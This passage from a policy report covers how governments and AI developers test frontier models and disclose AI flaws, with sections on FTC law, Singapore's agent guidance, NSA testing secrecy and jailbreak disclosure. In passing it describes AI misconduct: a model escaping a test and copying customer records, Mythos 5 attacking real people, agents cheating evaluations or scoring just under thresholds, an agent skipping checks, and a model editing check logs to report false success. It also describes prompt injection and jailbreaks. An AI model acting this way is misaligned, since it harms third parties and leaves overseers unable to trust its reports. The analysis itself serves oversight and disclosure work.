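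Existing consumer protection law could apply to new AI behaviour, as in this hypothetical case. A developer advertises that it tests dangerous models in isolation from the internet. An engineer misconfigures one test, and the model gets out and copies customer records from a small online shop. The advertisement was false, and the FTC could call it deceptive if it influenced people deciding whether to trust the developer with their data. The FTC could also argue that the careless testing was unfair, because the shop's customers had no way to protect themselves and proper isolation would have cost little. Neither argument would require the FTC to establish what the model was trying to do.

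An awkward side effect of this approach is that the FTC can more easily accuse a company of deception if it has published detailed safety promises than if it has promised nothing. The unfairness test still applies to companies that make no promises, but it requires substantial injury to consumers, so it would be hard to apply to a model that deceives its testers without harming any consumer.

How aggressively the FTC acts also depends on who leads it. In December 2025 it set aside an order it had issued a year earlier against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. But an investigation can influence design before any ruling. Axios reports that Anthropic said this investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models work.

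### Singapore's two agencies on AI agents

Differences between the NSA and the EU AI Office could come from local laws and politics as much as from the two bodies' roles. Singapore allows a cleaner comparison because two bodies under the same government wrote about AI agents within three months of each other.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published general guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024 and released a draft addendum on agents for public comment in October 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy, followed with its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, announced the framework at Davos on 22 January as the first comprehensive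 guide of its kind.

| | CSA | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Owners of AI systems | Organisations that deploy agents |
| Harms | Attacks on the system | Mistakes, unauthorised actions, unfair treatment, data breaches, disruption of connected systems |
| Method | Map the agent's workflow, find the weak points, apply controls at each stage of its life | Limit risks in advance, make people accountable, add technical controls, prepare users |
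| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The readers are nearly the same. IMDA's framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but the organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do. IMDA thus gives the deployer the responsibility that the EU's code gives the developer.

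CSA and IMDA differ more in the harms they cover. CSA said its 2024 guidelines did not specifically address AI safety, fairness or transparency, though some of the measures might help with them. IMDA includes unfair treatment and errors. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past.

For example, a bank might use an agent to open accounts for new customers, a task close to one of CSA's worked examples. A criminal could get his account approved by hiding instructions in an uploaded document. CSA's method should find this weakness, because the analyst traces where outside material enters the workflow. The agent might also reject honest applicants whose documents are in an unfamiliar format, and only IMDA's list gives the bank a reason to check for that.

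Suppose the bank rewards the agent for speed, and the agent starts skipping address checks. IMDA's categories of mistakes and unauthorised actions cover this directly. CSA's analyst might still catch it when asking what an attacker could gain from an agent that can skip a check. The remedy would be the same: other software would refuse to open an account until the check is complete.

Both agencies therefore want organisations to restrict an agent's tools and permissions, have people control consequential actions, and monitor the agent in use. IMDA adds measures aimed at people. These follow from the second and fourth dimensions Baker McKenzie (2026) lists, which are making humans "meaningfully accountable" and "enabling end-user responsibility". The bank would have to decide which employee answers for the agent, train staff to question it, and check that the person approving accounts still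 reads them after 500 correct ones in a row. It would also have to tell customers when they are dealing with an agent.

The two agencies' documents come from the same country and have similar readers and legal force, so the agencies' different remits are the most likely explanation for their different lists of harms. The overlap in measures is weaker evidence, because the agencies did not work independently. IMDA had CSA's draft available and refers readers to it for detail on security threats, so the controls may be similar because one agency borrowed from the other, rather than because different approaches led to the same controls.

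CSA is also an unusual cyber agency. It sits in the Prime Minister's Office, is managed by the ministry that oversees IMDA and, unlike the NCSC and the NSA's cyber staff, isn't part of an intelligence service. CSA and IMDA may therefore find it easier to divide their work than similar agencies in Britain or the United States would. Both documents came out before the break-ins of summer 2026 and advise organisations that run agents, so they offer little evidence on how either kind of agency would deal with a frontier model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

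## Who tests frontier models and who sees the results

In June 2026 the Trump administration gave the NSA the central role in testing frontier models for hacking ability, which had been part of the work of CAISI, NIST's civilian testing centre. A week later the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Because the country and the developers stayed the same, this is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what changes when a cyber agency takes over from a standards body. The comparison is imperfect because the models were becoming much better at hacking during the same months and CAISI kept testing them.

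### What CAISI published before June 2026

CAISI tested models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release testing on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026). CAISI would oversee the tests through a task force of several agencies, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, but the administration did not disclose the terms or what it would do if a model did badly.

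The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. The government could decide whether to publish the results. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. After the American institute became CAISI in 2025, the full assessments it published were of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek. NIST described the first of these assessments as a response to Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

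Even before the order to stop publishing, anyone who wanted to know how dangerous a new American model was depended mostly on its developer or the British institute. The order could remove only what CAISI was still publishing.

### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up a new testing system. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but Commerce did not get a leading role. A draft in May had not included Commerce in the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

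The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies choose a threshold, and a model that crosses it is a covered frontier model. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's results.

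A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The order provides no appeal. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who complained that "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." That is true of a released model, which the NSA can test much as any customer could. But the agency would presumably need the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

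If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release can come long before the public one, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks' security teams on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access under the order could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch.

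The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases".

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

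| Step | Who decides | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test and set the threshold | The NSA and other agencies | That the test measures cyber ability |
| Label a model | The NSA's director | Nothing, unless an official or the developer announces it |
| Give the government early access | The developer | Whatever the developer announces |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government | No criteria, and names only if someone releases them |
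| Release the model | The developer | The model itself and the developer's own account of its tests |

The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that deceived its testers but was poor at hacking. A presidential memorandum of 5 June does direct national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt for their own use is "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

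The order's testing section does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the government soon used other means to limit releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took both models off the market while the company strengthened their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that developers now face licensing in practice.

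CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the test results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has published no report on either model, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified withdrawing them.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The instruction came as concern grew that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other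 agencies.

Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed to the pause. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the *Journal* described it as a win for the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and for Cairncross. The White House did not explain the pause. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

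Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

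Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent the commerce secretary a sharper letter on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, and complained that its latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda. He also said the centre lacked stable leadership. The White House had removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director was filling in.

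The turnover makes the experiment harder to interpret, because a centre that keeps losing its director might publish less under any policy. Both letters also rely heavily on competition with China. Neither Budd nor Khanna specifically asked for reports on American models.

### What CAISI has published since

The pause ended for Chinese models on 17 July, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s story, when NIST published the 21-page *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with openly downloadable weights when it came out, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was five months old. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

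Six days later, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.3 and issued its guides on incidents in training and on measuring uplift. As of early December, NIST listed no assessment of an American model published since the June order.

Reports on Chinese models still give some information about American ones. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most cyber-capable American models averaged step 28.5.

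The testers also gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

The report does not name the leading American models in these comparisons, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer could get a model to do.

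Khanna's complaint about censorship has some support. CAISI's earlier report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found the model "highly censored in Chinese", according to NIST, but the main findings on GLM-5.2 don't mention censorship. The Kimi K3 report is weaker evidence because it covers only cyber abilities.

CAISI has a political instruction to report on Chinese models and doesn't need their makers' cooperation, which may help explain why it publishes on them and not on American ones. Concern about helping attackers does not fully explain the difference. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so a report that it can develop exploits might be more useful to them than the same finding about a closed American model. But they can also test GLM-5.2 themselves, so withholding the report would achieve little.

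### A framework that outsiders can't read

The order also required a "voluntary framework" with detailed rules for early access, including how officials must protect a developer's secrets. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, and the next day it briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

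The order classifies the test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that smaller developers left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read.

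On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That goes well beyond the order, which provides for early access only to models above the threshold. The wish is understandable, because an agency can't know which models are above the threshold without testing some that turn out to be below it. But the public has no way to check how much of this access the NSA has obtained.

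CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), which lists which models the framework covers and who may read it among the open questions.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a separate, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Auditing a company's controls may reveal weaknesses that testing its models would miss, but it does not replace public test results.

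As of December 2026, the United States has two government testing operations. The NSA plays a central role in the classified one, which measures models' cyber ability. The centre at NIST still does unclassified testing, but the assessments it publishes are of Chinese models.

### Britain's institute publishes more

The British AI Security Institute also has close ties to the security services. It works with the NCSC, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director, according to Transformer. Even so, the institute published its investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, naming the model and describing its faulty reasoning. CAISI has published nothing comparable on an American model since the order.

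Developers also publish some of the institute's findings in system cards, which are their own reports on a model's abilities and risks. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. Because developers choose what goes into system cards, the cards are a poor substitute for an independent report. But they do show that companies will give a government institute access even when some of its findings become public.

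Resources account for part of the difference. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it would probably find and publish more even under identical rules. Outsiders also can't tell how much it withholds. The comparison supports only the conclusion that a body can work closely with an intelligence agency and still publish useful results about named models.

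American secrecy could also reduce what Britain can publish. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the public would lose one of the few official sources of information about American models. Britain did not answer Axios' questions in August about whether it might be a trusted partner.

### The case for secrecy

The administration has said little in public to justify secrecy, but there are some good arguments for it. A detailed report can help attackers. If testers describe the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, anyone can copy them until the developer fixes the weakness. If they publish an exploit that the model wrote, criminals can use it without the model.

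Secrecy also protects the test. Once the tasks are public, their solutions may end up in training data, and a later model may score well because it has memorised the answers. CAISI researchers have documented AI agents cheating on evaluations. A public threshold could also help developers avoid the scheme. If it covered models that solve at least 60 of 100 tasks, for example, a developer could train its model to fail a few of them and release it with a score of 59.

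Developers' incentive to cheat depends on how much being covered would burden them. If Sacks is right that 30 days of government access doesn't delay a release, they have little reason to cheat. They have more reason if they expect a high score to lead to export controls.

A classified test can also use secret information. The NSA could base tasks on attack methods that foreign intelligence services don't know it has discovered. The British government made a similar argument in 2023 for setting up its own institute.

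Finally, companies may share more if they trust officials to keep it confidential. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attacks on it. A developer might refuse to answer if a competitor could read the reply. This concern justifies protecting trade secrets more than it justifies withholding every result. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish British findings in their system cards, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the halt.

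The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The case against secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

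Mistakes are likely even if everyone is competent, because these tests are small. Suppose the classified test had 41 tasks, like the V8 test, and a threshold of 50 per cent. A model that solved 20 would score 49 per cent and not get the label. But with so few tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 34 to 64 per cent, so the result barely indicates whether the true rate reaches the threshold. An outside statistician who saw the method could point this out.

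Open reports allow that kind of criticism. The Kimi K3 report states that its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark. It also warns that the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Readers can discount the scores if they think real networks are harder to attack. CAISI and the British institute updated the report three weeks after publishing it. Officials could correct a classified report too, but only the few people allowed to read it could suggest corrections.

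Without published results, there is also no common baseline. A hospital can't compare two American models, and a British tester can't check whether the NSA would reach the same verdict. A small developer also can't find out how close its model is to the threshold without approaching the government.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back one company's release while approving a rival's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that the public might never find out under the present arrangements.

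As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's evaluation standards. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and many of their staff already have security clearances. But they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the Department of Defense, which contains the NSA, would choose them and already funds much of their work.

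### Which results are dangerous to publish

Most of the arguments for secrecy apply to a test's contents rather than its results, and testers can publish scores while keeping the questions secret. CAISI and the British institute took a similar approach with Kimi K3, using both public and private tests and publishing scores.

Working exploits, prompts that defeat safeguards, and instructions for making a biological weapon are dangerous, but testers can withhold them and still report that a model produced them. Details of software flaws and weak safeguards become less dangerous once the developer has fixed the problem. Test tasks should stay secret while testers still need them. Anything that would reveal how an intelligence agency gets its information should also stay secret.

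Publishing overall scores is less dangerous, although a high score for an unreleased model could tell a foreign spy which company's weights to steal. After release, criminals can try the model themselves, and its developer may have already advertised its abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so an official label with similar information would reveal little. Publishing a precise threshold is harder to justify because developers could train their models to score just below it, but officials could reveal an old threshold after replacing it.

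The rules for choosing trusted partners and handling companies' secrets would be the least dangerous to publish. An attacker would gain almost nothing from reading them, and the White House has acknowledged that the framework isn't classified. National security therefore justifies the White House's refusal to publish them less than it justifies any other part of the policy.

It is harder to decide whether to publish findings about misaligned behaviour. An attacker who read the British report on Mythos 5 could try to exploit the model's faulty reasoning by telling it that a real company's network was part of a simulation. But the makers of other models with similar weaknesses needed to know about the problem. So did anyone about to give such a model access to the internet, because they couldn't prepare for a fault that only the supplier and an intelligence agency knew about.

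An NSA tester could find the same kind of behaviour while measuring how well a model hacks. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers when they think it appropriate, but does not require them to warn the model's users or other developers.

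## How flaws in AI systems are reported and disclosed

A tester who finds a flaw in ordinary software can follow an established procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The tester tells the maker first and the public later, usually once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. AI developers have started to adopt this procedure, and it works well for some of their problems.

### From the finder to a public identifier

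Suppose a researcher notices that a booking program used by several hundred gyms lets one member cancel another's place, a flaw much like the one Andrew's assistant exploited. She writes privately to the program's maker, explaining how to reproduce the problem. The company confirms it, rates its severity, usually on a standard scale from 0 to 10, and starts work on a fix. Neither side discloses the flaw in the meantime.

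The deadline stops the company from delaying action on the report indefinitely. According to Anthropic, people who find flaws by convention publish them after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The wait after a patch gives the gyms time to install it. The flaw also gets a public identifier, normally a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that the gyms, their suppliers and the makers of security scanners know they are discussing the same flaw.

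Someone who finds a flaw can turn to a coordinator if they can't reach the company, or if the flaw is in a component that many companies use. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken such reports since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). It arranges fixes among the affected companies and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding for good.

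### When a government keeps a flaw for itself

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a popular router can keep it secret and use it to break into foreign networks. Governments use a vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have at stake.

In November 2017, the White House published the American rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the maker submits it for review, and the NSA provides the secretariat. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, considers how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage that person could do, and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence. Members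 vote if they can't agree, and each year they reconsider every flaw they have kept secret. Britain's GCHQ described its own process in 2018. The default is to disclose a flaw, and the head of the NCSC chairs the oversight committee.

Anthropic quotes the US government's position that disclosing a flaw is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases. Keeping a flaw secret can cause widespread harm. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for years before April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's stolen tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack spread through the flaw to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

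Anyone who reports a flaw to the NCSC or the NSA is trusting an organisation that also has a use for unpatched flaws. Even if the agency passes every report to the maker, a company that doubts this may not report the flaw.

AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. If a rival has a probability *m* of finding the same flaw in any month, its chance of finding it within a year is 1 − (1 − *m*)¹². With *m* at 2%, that is about 22%. If AI tools raised *m* to 20%, it would be 93%. Even if an agency needed the flaw for only a week, the rest of the country would be exposed for that week.

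### Mythos Preview and the 90-day deadline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws in bulk, but said it would not make the model generally available, Tom's Hardware reported. Selected organisations could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic in effect applied coordinated disclosure to a whole model by giving defenders access first.

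Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Help Net Security reports that the scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them apparently of high or critical severity. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that more than 90% were real.

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers. Openwall (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

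| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, 967 of the flaws reported by then had no known patch more than five months later. The true number of unpatched flaws may be lower, because maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic.

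A disclosure deadline works on a company that is delaying a fix, but it does much less for a volunteer with 40 reports in her inbox. If the finder publishes on time, attackers get a description of an unfixed flaw. If the finder waits, users don't know they are exposed, and someone else's model may find the flaw anyway. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to a passage from its May update reproduced on longform.social.

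In its May update, Anthropic described its disclosure policy as following the 90-day convention, but the policy itself sets shorter targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic also promises in the policy to report flaws no faster than maintainers can handle them. Shorter deadlines make some sense when attackers move quickly. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches arrived, on average, seven days after exploits did.

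In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. He was right about the patches, but Anthropic had little choice about withholding the details, since publishing them early could have helped attackers exploit unpatched flaws. It has since begun to release details of the flaws whose disclosure period has ended.

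Anthropic has loosened its rules to let partners share findings with other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Some members of Congress had worried that secrecy would hinder defence.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, which set up the NSA's classified model tests, also required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. According to the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse would coordinate scanning for software flaws, confirm any that are found, and help set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle.

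The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, an AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. Reporting to it is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

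Reports come in through VINCE, an existing system run by CERT/CC's parent institute. Software sorts and ranks them, and CERT/CC then considers each for coordinated disclosure, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, told the publication that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months.

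It is much less clear who sees the reports. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law listed the participants, their responsibilities and the protection of confidential information among the questions the order left open. The Treasury had to consult the NSA's director when it formed the clearinghouse, and the order contains no rule on whether a flaw a company submits can enter the equities process. A company with a serious flaw to report would be sensible to ask for a written answer. Moussouris also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target". The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that someone might later subpoena the data, although a 2015 law on sharing cyber information may offer some protection.

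The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no figures, and the government doesn't appear to have published any since. Moussouris wanted a baseline from the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Alex Stamos, of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job and that the government should restaff CISA instead of building something new.

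Anthropic's numbers suggest that the clearinghouse would add little by only collecting more reports, because maintainers already have more than they can handle. It would help more if it removed duplicates, found people to write patches, and told water companies which patches to install first.

In all of this, AI is used to find flaws in ordinary software. The clearinghouse's stated job doesn't include problems in how an AI model behaves.

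### Ways round a model's safeguards

Companies that sell AI make much the same distinction. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 of them and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Those that did usually accepted reports of unauthorised access to data (90%) or prompt injection (71%). Far fewer accepted reports of false answers (17%) or jailbreaks (27%), which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Yet Piao and colleagues found that most incidents involving these companies in a public database of AI incidents concerned harmful content.

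The companies have some reason to treat jailbreaks separately. An engineer can fix the gym program by adding a check that the booking belongs to the person cancelling it. Safeguards trained into a model are harder to fix because attackers can reword their requests. Google argues that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and doesn't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views can be true if engineers can block a class of jailbreaks in days but need years to make a model robust.

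A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. This is similar to 20 companies sharing a faulty component, except that there is no component to replace. If a model's weights are freely downloadable, no one can patch the copies already in use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore recommends deciding what to publish case by case, based on how severe a weakness is, how easily it transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch it.

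AI flaws also have no agreed severity score, which mattered in June 2026. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a reported cyber jailbreak that they describe as narrow led the government to impose the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the industry had no consistent way to rate jailbreaks and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

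The draft runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

Assessors can raise the result if, for example, no fix is in sight, but they can't lower it. The first item makes the score depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging program. In December 2021, before anyone else could find it, that would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores 0. The score is a sensible measure of extra danger, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard works. A model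 that ignored its safeguards every time would still score 0 if its help was useless.

### Proposals to adapt the scheme

In September 2025, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute considered in *From bugs to bypasses* how much of the procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities could carry over to flaws in AI systems. According to Professional Security, they drew on the NCSC's vulnerability disclosure toolkit and the institute's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, some of which pay for reports of safeguard weaknesses.

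According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies advise developers to define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left the harder questions for research: how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how companies should handle an attack that works on several models, and how open a programme should be.

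Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer some of the questions about how to report flaws in AI systems, drawing on bad experiences. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, evidence of a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving such weapons, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to disclose even problems the company has fixed. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose system has the same weakness. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from recording dangers, because the records would be evidence that they knew.

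Under the proposal, confidentiality would lapse after a fix or a set period, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish how they grade severity. Later, an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC would grade reports, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to respond. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach in its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers warn other companies. The programme doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

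In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address a more basic problem: people don't know where to send a report. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. With advice from 49 experts, they then built a single form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases.

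Longpre and colleagues' reporting form accepts any AI flaw, whether or not an attacker could use it, unlike the corporate programmes they surveyed. They treat the safety engineer's "hazard" and the security specialist's "vulnerability" as meaning much the same thing. The form sorts reports by whether harm has occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. There is no evidence yet on whether the form speeds up fixes. Some of its reports go to CERT/CC, whose analysts are also meant to handle Gold Eagle's reports.

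### A tendency has no line to patch

Misalignment fits the scheme even less well. Suppose an outside testing firm asks a model to repair a program and report whether the program now passes its checks. In 4 of 100 runs, the model edits the log of the checks without being told to and reports success. The firm catches this every time.

The flaw comes from the model's training, which may also make it misreport its work on tasks that nobody has tried. If the developer retrains it to leave logs alone, the model might still mislead people in some other way.

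A 90-day deadline also assumes that both sides can tell when the problem is fixed, which is hard. Even if the developer runs the test 50 more times and sees no edited logs, a model that still edited logs 4% of the time would pass all 50 runs about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰).

### Reports after something has gone wrong

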